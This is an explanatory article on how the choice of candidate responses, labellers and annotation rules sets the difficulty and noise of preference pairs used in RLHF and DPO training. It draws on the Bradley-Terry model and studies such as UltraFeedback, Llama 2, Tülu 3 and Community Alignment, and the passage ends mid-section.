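# How the choice of candidate responses and annotation rules sets the difficulty and noise of preference pairs

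## What is a preference pair, and what makes one easy, close or noisy?

A preference pair is a prompt, two responses to it, and a label saying which response is better. The better response is called chosen and the other rejected. After a language model has been trained to predict the next word in text, developers train it on preference pairs so that it gives answers people find useful and safe. Comparisons suit this purpose because they are easy for labellers to make. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, points out that few raters could justify scoring an answer 7.3 rather than 8.1, while many can tell which of two answers is more accurate.

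UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 pairs of responses rated by a language model, contains the prompt "How many chloroplasts do hyenas have?" One response explains that animals have no chloroplasts, and the other puts the number at around 100. The first is clearly better, and the ratings were 10 and 2. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) prints this pair among those with the widest rating difference in the dataset, along with some pairs whose ratings are equal. In one of those, the prompt asks for a creative replacement for the word INSERT in a sentence about adding ideas to a brainstorming session. Both responses use INFUSE, and the only difference is that one also changes "to" to "into". Both scored 8. The dataset still lists one as chosen and the other as rejected, and a model trained on it receives that label in the same form as the one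 for the hyena pair.

A reward model gives each response a single score. Training adjusts it to lower the loss −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where x is the prompt, y_w the chosen response, y_l the rejected one, r the score, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) the logistic function. The loss falls as the chosen response's score rises relative to the rejected one's. Adding the same constant to both scores does not change the loss, so the pairs indicate which response is better but not whether either is good. Developers then train the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving far from its starting version.

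Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It compares the language model being trained with a frozen reference copy. For each response, it computes the log ratio of the probability under the trained model to the probability under the reference copy. The margin m is the log ratio for the chosen response minus the log ratio for the rejected one. The loss is −log σ(βm), where the constant β controls how freely the model may depart from the reference. Each update pushes the chosen response up and the rejected response down, with a multiplier of β(1 − σ(βm)). This multiplier is small when the model already ranks the pair as labeled and large when it ranks the pair the other way. If the model ranks a pair correctly but the label is reversed, the update therefore pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction.

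### From prompt to labelled pair

To make preference pairs, a developer first collects prompts, which may come from users' questions, existing question sets or forum posts. The developer then generates candidate responses for somebody to compare. *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice, in which the starting model writes several responses to each prompt, up to a few dozen, at different temperatures (the setting that controls how random its choice of words is). The number of prompts ranges from about a thousand to a hundred thousand.

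The third step is pairing, which in the practice Scheid and colleagues describe means drawing two of the several available responses at random. They regard this as a waste of labelling money. The rejected response need not come from the same model as the chosen one. Zhao lists earlier versions of the model, generators built to misbehave, and human-written alternatives as other sources. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, found that the responses in public datasets come from different kinds of sources. Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset pairs responses from models of one family, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset pairs Reddit replies presumably written by people, and in UltraFeedback both the responses and the ratings come from language models.

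The responses then go to a labeller, which can be a crowdworker, a specialist, a program that checks the answer, or an LLM judge (a language model used in place of a person). The annotation policy covers who labels, with what instructions, on what scale, and how several labels are combined into one. In many datasets, a judge rates each response separately instead of comparing them directly, and the builders call the higher-rated one "chosen". The hyena pair was labelled this way.

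In the last step, filtering, the builders remove pairs they distrust. Pang and colleagues describe removing pairs with a small rating difference as common practice. The cut-off matters a good deal because about half of the pairs in UltraFeedback differ by less than one point in rating.

The choice of candidate responses limits what annotation rules can achieve. Zhao warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the pairs may teach format and blunt refusals but little about subtle truthfulness. If the two responses are too alike, the labels become noisy and expensive, and instructions to labellers cannot make nearly identical responses differ in quality.

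### The Bradley-Terry model

To put numbers on "too alike", nearly all of this literature uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. It assigns each response a hidden score, r, and makes the chance of preferring one response a logistic function of the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Here Δ is the quality gap, the difference in underlying quality between the two responses. A pair is easy if the gap is large and close if it is small. The gap is measured in log-odds, so a gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the better response, and a gap of 3 means about 20 to 1. The eight points between the two hyena answers on the ten-point scale suggest a large gap, but rating points are a different unit and don't give the value of Δ.

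If two people label the same pair independently and each picks the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². The first term is the probability that both pick the better response, and the second is the probability that both pick the worse one.

| Quality gap | Chance that a labeller picks the better response | Chance that two labellers agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.55 | about 50% |
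| 1 | 0.73 | about 61% |
| 3 | 0.95 | about 91% |

By these figures, even two attentive people who share one standard of quality contradict each other half the time at a gap of 0.2, and about 40% of the time at a gap of 1. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated the effect over a whole dataset. It drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model with no other source of error, and 33.6% of them marked the response with the lower true score as better. A dataset in which every pair had a gap of about 0.7 would give the same share.

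Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, explain how the gap affects the search for labelling errors. Under the model, the log-probabilities of the two possible labels differ by exactly the gap. At a gap of 0.2 the two labels are nearly equally likely, so we learn almost nothing about the labeller from a surprising one. At a gap of 3 the wrong label is twenty times less likely than the right one, and a labeller who gives it repeatedly has a problem.

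### Agreement rate and kappa

The agreement rate is the share of pairs on which two labellers give the same label. Since two people pressing buttons at random would also agree now and then, researchers often report kappa, which corrects the rate for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With two labels, each given equally often, chance agreement is one half and kappa is twice the agreement rate, minus one. The three rows of the table then have kappas of about 0.01, 0.21 and 0.82.

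The correction accounts for how often each labeller uses each label, but not for how close the pairs are. In a dataset with equal numbers of pairs at gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3, labellers who behave exactly as the model predicts will have an agreement rate of about 67% and a kappa of about 0.35, which many readers would take as a sign of sloppy work. Replacing the close pairs with easy ones would raise both numbers sharply, even with the same labellers working no better than before. The agreement rates of 73% and 76% that Shen and colleagues quote from two early and influential projects are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how close the pairs were.

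Brocai and Becker tested how misleading an average over all pairs can be. They simulated LLM judges that each matched the human label on exactly 60% of pairs and differed only in which pairs they got wrong. Judges that erred on pairs with wide gaps recovered the true ranking much less well. Brocai and Becker also ran six real models on two collections of school texts that people had already scored, showing each pair in both orders. A judge's consistency on the pairs with the widest gaps was strongly correlated with how well it reproduced the human ranking (0.90), while its consistency on the closest pairs was only weakly correlated (0.25, which chance could explain). These correlations rest on twelve data points from one domain, so the exact values are uncertain, but their direction matches what the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

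### Four things called noise

Strictly, label noise means labels that differ from those the intended standard of judgement would give. In practice, people use "noise" for four things that have different causes and need different remedies.

The simplest kind of noise is a random slip, as when a tired labeller hits the wrong key or misreads the prompt. Shen and colleagues imitate slips by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a fixed share of pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) uses graded labels such as "slightly better" and "much better", and replaces some of them with a random draw from the whole scale. It also tests a milder corruption that moves a label one step up or down. The paper calls this corruption systematic, but its direction is random, so much of the error should cancel over many labels.

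On a close pair with a gap of 0.2, 45% of labels favour the worse response even when labellers are attentive. More care will remove these labels only if it reveals a difference the labeller had missed, but collecting more labels per pair will gradually show which response is slightly better.

Careful labellers can disagree without anyone making an error, because they value different things. UltraFeedback contains the prompt "Hello! How have you been?" with two responses that both scored 7. One says that an AI has no feelings and offers to help. The other says that it is doing well and returns the question. A labeller who dislikes machines claiming an inner life will pick the disclaimer every time, and one who finds the disclaimer tiresome will pick the friendly reply.

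Systematic bias is a shared preference among labellers for some feature that the intended standard does not reward. Length is a common example, where labellers favour the longer answer even when the extra text adds nothing. *ABC-Align* (2026) simulates a purely biased labeller. Its scoring rule is the true one plus a fixed shift in an arbitrary direction, with no extra randomness, and the larger the shift, the more of its labels are wrong.

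The Bradley-Terry model handles coin-flip labels well because it treats each label as a random draw. It fits slips nearly as well. If labellers reverse one label in ten at random, true gaps of 0.2, 1 and 3 look like gaps of about 0.16, 0.78 and 1.83. The estimates shrink, most of all for the easy pairs, but the same response stays ahead in every pair and the gaps stay in the same order. When Shen and colleagues flipped more labels, they saw the same shrinkage in trained reward models, whose predicted probabilities moved closer to one half.

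Disagreement and bias break the assumptions themselves. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists them: preferences form a consistent order, a single score determines them, only the difference in scores matters, and it makes no difference who the annotator is. In the greeting example, half the labellers might favour the disclaimer with a gap of 3 and the other half might favour the friendly reply just as strongly. Two labellers from the same half would then agree 91% of the time, but two drawn at random from the whole pool would agree 50% of the time. The pooled labels would split evenly, so the fitted gap would be zero, as if the two replies were equally good, even though every labeller prefers one of them. In the pooled data, this pair would look the same as the one about INFUSE.

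Collecting more pairwise labels does not necessarily help. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that when annotators are of different types, no finite number of pairwise labels can identify the distribution of their preferences, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Preference datasets that keep each annotator's labels are also scarce, according to *Whose Gold?* (2026). One exception is MultiPref, in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each of 10,461 pairs, and the two groups disagreed substantially. The cause is unclear, because experts and crowdworkers may value different things or may only differ in how many errors they notice.

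Bias causes a different problem, because the model fits the labels well but measures the wrong thing. If the shorter of two answers is better by a gap of 1, but labellers unknowingly add 4 to the score of anything long, the worse answer appears better by 3. Two such labellers agree 91% of the time, nearly always on the wrong response, so high agreement doesn't prove that labels are right. A larger sample only makes the estimate of this false gap more precise. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes extensions that add parameters to the Bradley-Terry model, one for each evaluator's reliability and others for bias towards a group of items. These extensions require knowing who gave each label or which feature attracts the bias, and often nobody has thought to ask about the feature.

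A small bias also affects close pairs most, because a fixed bias can only reverse a preference when the gap between the responses is smaller than the bias. In Brocai and Becker's experiment with LLM judges, GPT-5.4-mini compared reading passages that teachers had ranked. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 96% of the pairs with the widest gaps and on 66% of the closest. The changes weren't random. When the verdict changed with the order, the model had picked the first text shown 97% of the time. On student essays, it almost always picked the second in such cases. If a developer showed each pair once, in one order, this judge's labels would look stable on a rerun, but on many close pairs they would reflect only which text came first.

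### Two meanings of difficulty

Papers on preference data often use "difficult" or "hard" to describe pairs, but with two different meanings. Pang and colleagues measure difficulty by subtracting the rejected response's rating from the chosen response's rating, so a smaller difference means a more difficult pair. This difference is an estimate of the quality gap, and it does not depend on which model is later trained on the pair.

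In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) call a pair difficult if a model fails to rank it as labelled. They record the training step after which a model reliably separates the chosen response from the rejected one, on pairs held out of training. Because this requires checking the model after every update, they also use a measure that takes less compute. They train a model with DPO on one half of the data and compute its loss on each pair in the other half. The two measures order the pairs very similarly, with correlations of about 0.93. The order was also largely consistent across 40 runs with four models and different samples of the data, which suggests that it isn't only due to chance in one training run.

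The two meanings differ, because a pair with a wide gap between its responses can still be difficult for a model. In one pair that Gao and colleagues print, the prompt asks for the sum of 62944725 and 438869736559012. One response is correct and the other is wrong by a factor of about ten. Anyone with a calculator could label the pair confidently, yet it sits near the limit of what their 7-billion-parameter model could learn to rank. Mislabelling can also make an easy pair difficult. If the labels on the hyena pair were swapped, the gap would stay wide, but any competent model would rank the responses the opposite way from the label, so the pair would count as extremely difficult. Some of the pairs with the highest loss in Gao and colleagues' data do look mislabelled.

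Studies disagree about how closely the measures correlate in real datasets. Gao and colleagues sorted pairs into three bands by loss and found that rating differences, whether from GPT-4 or from a reward model, overlapped heavily between the bands. Pang and colleagues report a clear relation between rating difference and loss. They call it positive, which would literally mean that pairs with larger rating differences are harder to learn, but their surrounding argument requires the opposite. Their report is therefore weak evidence against Gao and colleagues' finding.

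*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses a definition in between the two, in which a pair is difficult if the model's own DPO scores for the two responses are close. This is also a small gap, but in the model's estimate of quality, so it can occur even when every human labeller prefers the same response. Results about "hard pairs" in one sense, including which pairs are worth training on, may not hold in another, so difficulty below means a small quality gap unless stated otherwise.

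## How does the choice of sampling models set the gap between two responses?

A developer determines much of a pair's difficulty by choosing where the two responses come from. Suppose that the quality of a model's responses to a given prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Quality here is the hidden score in the Bradley-Terry model, so s is in log-odds. Real responses depart from this distribution. For example, answers to an arithmetic problem are either right or wrong, so their quality forms two clusters. The assumption is still useful because it gives the gap between responses for every sampling method as a multiple of s.

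### Two samples from one model

The simplest method is to run one model twice on the same prompt. The difference between two independent draws follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation √2 × s, because the variances add. The average size of such a difference, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation:

average gap = √(2/π) × √2 × s = 2s/√π ≈ 1.13s

Gaps vary a lot around this average. About 11% of pairs have a gap below 0.2s, and about 16% have a gap above 2s. The formula does not include the model's average quality. A better model improves both responses, so the pair is as hard to label as before unless the spread also changes.

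The reliability of the labels depends on s. If s is 1, a labeller who follows the Bradley-Terry model will pick the worse response in slightly more than a quarter of pairs. If s is 0.5, the share rises to about 37%, and even a reward model that scored every response by its true quality would agree with only about 63% of the labels.

Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset (HH-RLHF) is close to this case because its responses come from a single family of models. These models differ in size or training stage, so their average response quality may differ, but they share most of their training and tend to produce similar responses.

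### Two versions or two temperatures

Meta collected over a million comparisons for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt and then chose between two responses. To get more variety, Meta sampled the two responses from different variants of the model and varied the temperature.

Using two variants adds a difference in average quality, d, to the random spread. The stronger model's lead on a given prompt then follows a normal distribution with mean d and standard deviation √2 × s. The weaker model writes the better response when this lead is negative, which happens with probability Φ(−d/(√2 × s)), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If the averages differ by s, this happens in about 24% of pairs, and labeling by model strength alone would get those pairs wrong.

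The difference in averages has to be large before it changes the gap much. At d = s, the average gap is 1.40s, only a quarter more than for two samples from one model. At d = 2s it is 2.10s, but by then the stronger model wins 92% of the pairs. A reward model can do well on such pairs by learning to recognise the stronger model's style, even if that style is unrelated to quality.

Temperature instead changes the spread of response quality. If two settings have the same average quality but spreads of s and 2s, the average gap between a response from each is about 1.78s. A high temperature may also lower average quality, and the effect of a given temperature varies between models. Meta drew up to 100 responses per prompt at several temperatures and recorded the highest score from its reward model at each. After reinforcement learning, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 responses was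 1.2 to 1.3. The best temperature had shifted during training, and Meta concluded that developers need to readjust it as they go. A developer who keeps the temperature fixed over several rounds of data collection may therefore get an unplanned change in spread between rounds.

Meta's pairs seem to have been mostly close, despite the two variants and the varied temperatures. Annotators marked how much better the chosen response was. On held-out helpfulness pairs, Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with 80.7% of the labels marked "significantly better" and 54.7% of those with the lowest mark, "negligibly better" or unsure. Its accuracy over all the held-out pairs was 63.2%, so at most a third of them can have been marked "significantly better". The same reward model scored higher on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF (72.0%) and on the Reddit replies in the Stanford dataset (80.0%), even though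 Meta had trained it on all of Meta's own helpfulness data. Longer conversations and different labellers may explain part of the difference. A perfect reward model would also reach 63% at s = 0.5, so the low figure doesn't by itself show that the labels or the reward model were bad.

Meta collected labels in weekly batches and sampled the candidates for each batch from its newest models, because a reward model becomes inaccurate on kinds of response it has not seen. Under the normal model, switching to newer models makes pairs neither easier nor harder, because the improvement raises the quality of both responses.

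### The best against the worst

A developer who wants wider gaps can draw several responses, score them, and pair the highest with the lowest. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average gap is 2.06s with four responses and 2.85s with eight. Widening it further takes many more responses, since even 100 give a gap of only about 5s.

Meta's figures show the same effect at the upper end of the reward distribution. As Meta drew more responses per prompt, the highest reward kept rising while the median stayed the same. Meta used the top response as an example for the model to imitate, but if it were paired with a median response instead, the reward gap would grow as more responses were drawn.

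These calculations assume that the developer knows the true quality of each response. In practice, the scores come from a reward model or an LLM judge and contain errors. Suppose each score equals the true quality plus an independent error with standard deviation u. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + u²), which is larger than s, and the highest and lowest of four scores differ by 2.06 × √(s² + u²) on average.

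Part of this difference is luck, because the top response is usually both better than average and scored with a favourable error. On average, only the fraction s²/(s² + u²) of a score difference reflects true quality. If the errors are as large as the real differences (u = s), this fraction is one half. The highest- and lowest-scoring of four responses then differ by 2.91s in score and 1.46s in quality. With eight responses, these gaps grow to 4.03s and 2.01s, but the score gap is still twice the quality gap.

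Picking extremes does make the labels more reliable. With u = s, the score puts two randomly drawn responses in the wrong order 25% of the time, but the highest- and lowest-scoring of four only about 10% of the time. Picking extremes is therefore a reasonable way to reduce reversed labels, as long as nobody treats the score difference as a measurement of the quality gap.

The weak point of this argument is its assumption that the errors are independent. If the judge likes long answers, its errors will depend on length, and the top response will tend to be long and the bottom one short. Half of the selected score difference in the example would then come from length. The developer would in effect have selected the pairs that teach this bias most clearly, and using more candidates would strengthen that selection.

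### A pool of models

UltraFeedback gives each prompt four responses from a pool of many models of various sizes and families, with ratings from GPT-4. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes an adaptation of this procedure, including the method for turning the ratings into a pair. The method averages each response's ratings over several aspects, takes the response with the highest average as chosen, and picks the rejected one at random from the others.

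If the averages of the models in the pool have standard deviation t, and each model's responses have standard deviation s, two responses from different models have an average gap of 1.13 × √(s² + t²). When t = s, the average gap is 1.60s.

Choosing the best of four responses widens the gap only modestly, because the random partner is often good too. The best response lies 1.03s above the mean and the other three lie on average 0.34s below it, so the average gap is 1.37s. In a third of cases the partner is the second-best response, which is only 0.73s behind on average.

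| How the developer picks the two responses | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Two samples from one model | 1.13s |
| One sample from each of two models whose averages differ by s | 1.40s |
| Two samples from different models in a pool with t = s | 1.60s |
| Best of four from one model, and a random other | 1.37s |
| Best of four from a pool with t = s, and a random other | 1.94s |
| Best and worst of four from one model | 2.06s |
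| Best and worst of eight from one model | 2.85s |

All of these figures assume error-free scores. We can also use them to estimate how much ratings vary in UltraFeedback, where the median rating difference is about one point, based on Pang and colleagues' figures. If ratings are normally distributed, the median gap between the best of four responses and one of the others chosen at random is about 1.24 standard deviations. The ratings of the four responses to a typical prompt would then have a standard deviation of only about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale, and some of that spread comes from the judge's errors. So a pool can produce many pairs that its own judge rates almost equally.

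Lambert and colleagues replaced the older models in UltraFeedback's pool with newer ones and drew four models at random for each prompt. GPT-4o rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The rejected response had to have a lower average rating than the chosen one, which rules out exact ties such as the INFUSE pair. They also added pairs in which one response came from the Tülu model they were about to train and the other from the pool. Among the pairs built from prompts they had used in an earlier training stage, 19,444 included a response from the Tülu model and 96,911 did not.

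The gap in these mixed pairs depends on how the developer's model compares with the pool. If it is much weaker than most of the pool, its responses will usually be rejected and the pairs will be easy. Lambert and colleagues suspect the opposite mismatch in UltraFeedback, whose responses came mainly from models less capable than the 70-billion-parameter model they were training. The gap between two such responses may be wide, but the chosen one can still be worse than what the model would write without further training. Whether a model learns more from its own samples or from a pool seems to depend on the model. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3 gained more from its own samples, while the smaller Phi-2 gained more from UltraFeedback's responses.

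Lambert and colleagues also constructed almost 20,000 pairs with a deliberate gap between the responses. They took prompts with explicit constraints, such as a required format, and had GPT-4o rewrite each one to relax a constraint. A response to the rewritten prompt breaks the original constraint, so it can serve as the rejected response to the original prompt. The two responses may look similar even though one is clearly better.

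### How alike are the responses in a pair?

The gap in quality between two responses is hard to observe, but the similarity of their content is easy to compute. Shen and colleagues used a sentence-embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each pair of responses, they calculated the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. HH-RLHF had many more highly similar pairs than UltraFeedback. Other embedding models gave strongly correlated results, so the finding doesn't depend on which model they chose.

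This is consistent with a single model family writing more uniformly than a mixed pool. But the two datasets also differ in their prompts and response lengths, and the comparison cannot separate these influences. Similarity also does not measure the quality gap. A right and a wrong answer to a sum may differ in only one digit, and two good essays on the same question may have little in common.

Shen and colleagues then tested whether dissimilar pairs are more useful. They trained reward models on pairs with a similarity below 0.8 and compared them with reward models trained on the same number of random pairs from the same dataset. The dissimilar pairs often gave better accuracy for a model with 350 million parameters, but made little difference for models with a billion or more. Larger models may learn from differences that the smallest one misses, or similarity below 0.8 may be a poor guide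 to which pairs carry information.

### Does a pool guarantee variety?

The normal model treats quality as a single number, and adding models with different averages to the pool widens the gap. But a dataset can only record a difference in people's values if the two responses differ in the relevant way. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every candidate is secular, both groups will see two similar replies and choose between them on minor points. Their labels will then not show the disagreement, however many labellers the developer hires.

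To find out whether this happens, Zhang and colleagues first measured what people prefer. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India), matched to the national population on age, gender, education and region. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or writing help. Every prompt came with four responses. One was the default response from Llama 3.3 70B, and the other three varied along a dimension of values, with one at each end and one balanced.

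For most prompts, the dimension came from Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, who identified two main dimensions of variation in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, deference to authority) to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy, tolerance, participation). Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 0, 0.5 or 1 according to its position and averaged each person's scores. Most people were near the middle, but in every country a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four quadrants. The countries were similar to one another, perhaps because the prompts were everyday and non-political.

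They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models from several companies, ran each model 20 times at temperature 1, and had GPT-4o judge whether each response was closer to one end or the other than the balanced response was. In English, almost all the models' scores were in the secular-rational and self-expression quadrant. The researchers took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that 41% of people scored at least that high on both. The pattern was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

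The 41% excludes every case in which a participant picked the default Llama response. Americans picked it 61% of the time and Indians 35%, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default usually duplicated one end of the dimension and so skewed the options. With the default included, people's scores moved towards self-expression, although many remained on the survival side. The 41% therefore measures preferences among the three prepared responses, and doesn't show that the other 59% dislike what models write by default.

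On average across the models, only 15% of sets of four responses drawn independently from one model included a response that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Changing the temperature didn't reliably help, since a model can express the same outlook in different words. When GPT-4o received the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" four times, every reply began with "Of course!" and most went on to ask what was on the user's mind.

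Combining models doesn't solve the problem if they all have the same tendencies. In the earlier arithmetic, t is close to zero on these dimensions, even if it is large for accuracy or fluency. Zhang and colleagues cite a study by Jiang and colleagues, which used 26,000 open-ended prompts from real users and also found that different models often wrote very similar responses. The 21 models that Zhang and colleagues compared, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025 or before, and later models may behave differently.

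### What training can learn from uniform candidates

To test whether a lack of variety among candidate responses affects the trained model, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that varied only the candidates. They took prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and other topics between 1,500 people and 21 models. They consider it the most diverse public preference dataset before their own. They created three versions, each with four responses per prompt. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B generated each response independently. The second kept PRISM's original responses from the 21 models. In the third, Llama generated all four responses together and was instructed to make them differ in values.

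An LLM judge based on GPT-4o then labelled each version four times, once for each end of the two dimensions. When the target was traditional values, for example, it chose the most traditional of the four responses and rejected the other three. The researchers used the results to train two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in four ways: showing the model ten examples in its instructions, fine-tuning it on the chosen responses, DPO, and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt). The judge then compared the trained model's responses with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means that training had no effect on the target value.

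For the 8-billion-parameter model after DPO, the win rates were as follows:

| Target value | One model, independent samples | 21 models, independent samples | One model, four varied responses written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

With independent samples from one model, training towards traditional or survival values had practically no effect. Ties explain much of this. If four responses are equally secular, the judge has no basis for calling one the most traditional, so the researchers picked the chosen response arbitrarily. DPO then receives three pairs from each such prompt with a randomly chosen winner, and over thousands of prompts the updates mostly cancel. These labels were noise even though the judge applied its standard consistently, because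 the responses didn't differ on the trait being judged.

Training on the independent samples had some success, so Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe it as a failure in every case. Sampling from 21 models did better than sampling from one on both of the rarer values, and training towards self-expression worked to some extent with any candidates. But a single model that wrote four varied responses beat the pool of 21 by a wide margin for every value in the table.

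### Negatively-correlated sampling

Zhang and colleagues call their method negatively-correlated sampling. One kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely, whereas in independent sampling the first response has no influence on the second. They instructed a single model to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Because the model writes all four in one output, the earlier responses are in its context when it writes the later ones.

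Although the instruction doesn't mention religion, tradition or security, the share of candidate sets with at least one traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival response rose from 30% to 53%. For the prompt about procrastination, GPT-4o now wrote one reply that treated the delay as a sign that the user needed a break, one that offered to talk through the task, one that urged the user to try just five minutes of work, and one that defended slowing down for its own sake. The models could evidently express these outlooks but didn't by default.

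Negative correlation alone can't explain an increase of this size. If a traditional response appears with frequency p, four independent samples include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. If the four samples instead overlap as little as possible and p stays the same, that probability can reach at most 4p, or 1 if p is at least 1/4. The improvement is greatest at p = 1/4, where the probability rises from 68% to 100%, a factor of about 1.46. That factor would raise 15% to only 22%, far below 60%. The instruction must therefore also have made traditional responses more frequent overall. A developer who only removes near-duplicates from many ordinary samples would get the smaller part of the benefit.

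The improvement in training was broad but not universal. Fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter model towards secular-rational values reached only 57%, perhaps because the model already leaned that way. In one case, the varied candidates did worse than the pool of 21 models. With ten survival-oriented responses as examples in its instructions, the same model had a win rate of 43% when the examples were varied candidates and 49% when they came from the pool. This result contradicts the paper's claim that the method helps in every setting.

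They then used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators chose among three varied responses and one default response, and in later turns among four varied ones. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, so the dataset shows how opinions divide over a given set of candidates, which one label per prompt cannot show.

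Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence for the method is weaker than the evidence against independent sampling. Finding two important dimensions on which ordinary candidates fail is enough to show that they are inadequate, but showing that varied candidates are adequate would require testing many more kinds of preference. The same judge labelled the training data and measured the results. This isolates the effect of the candidates by keeping the standard constant, but the judge agreed with human labels on only 78% to 86% of test comparisons, and no people with traditional or survival values rated the trained models. The win rates also measure only which response better expresses a given value, not whether a model that has to write four different responses at once writes less accurate or less helpful ones.

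## Can the stronger model's response simply be labelled the better one?

A developer who pairs a strong model with a weak one could skip the judge and always label the strong model's response as chosen. Some labels would be wrong. Under the normal model from the previous section, the share would be about 24% if the two averages differ by s. But labelling this way costs nothing, whereas the GPT-4o ratings behind the Tülu 3 preference data cost about $10,000.

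Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this rule in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They also argue that a model can improve by learning the difference between two responses, even if neither is better than what the model already writes, which they call delta learning.

### Learning from two weak responses

A pilot experiment trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback pairs after removing all responses by models rated near or above the smaller Llama 3.2 3B. Training it to imitate the chosen responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Using DPO on the same pairs of chosen and rejected responses instead raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5.

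A second experiment defined quality as the number of bold section headings in a response. Llama 3.2 3B initially wrote 5.9 headings on average. After training to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, it wrote 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. DPO on pairs with three headings in both responses had almost no effect. DPO evidently moved the model in the direction of the difference between the two responses, far past the number of headings in either.

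The main experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the version of Tülu 3 trained on example answers but not yet on preference pairs. Geng and colleagues kept the Tülu 3 prompts but replaced the responses. For every prompt, a small model wrote the chosen response and the next smaller model in the same family wrote the rejected one. The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference pairs used for DPO | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Score of Tülu-3-8B-SFT after training |
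|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, labelled by GPT-4o | several larger models | 63.0 |

The pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B did as well as the original data, although GPT-4o rated their chosen responses lower (3.98 out of 5 on average, against 4.44). The 0.4-point difference in average benchmark score means little because it comes almost entirely from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark scored by an LLM judge, on which the trained model's score rose by 23.9 points. On the other ten benchmarks, both datasets gave an average gain of about 4.3 points. Geng and colleagues also reported the best of five training runs, following the Tülu 3 team's practice.

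GPT-4o agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of these pairs. If GPT-4o's labels were perfect, the two Qwen averages would differ by about 1.2s under the normal model. Training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave 62.9, slightly less than the 63.4 from the size rule. Reversing almost a fifth of the labels made little difference, probably because the responses in many of those pairs were close in quality.

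Labelling the larger model's response as the better one fails where the larger model is worse. Qwen 2.5 3B resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) less well than Qwen 2.5 1.5B, with average scores of 57.6 and 71.1 on three tests. After training on pairs of their responses, Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original data lowered it less, to 79.1. A developer who labels by size treats the larger model's weaknesses as improvements, and will not see them in average benchmark scores.

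### Twenty-one pairings

To find out how large the gap has to be, Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in all 21 possible combinations. They used the same 100,000 prompts for every pair and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen. GPT-4o rated 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate each pair's average quality gap.

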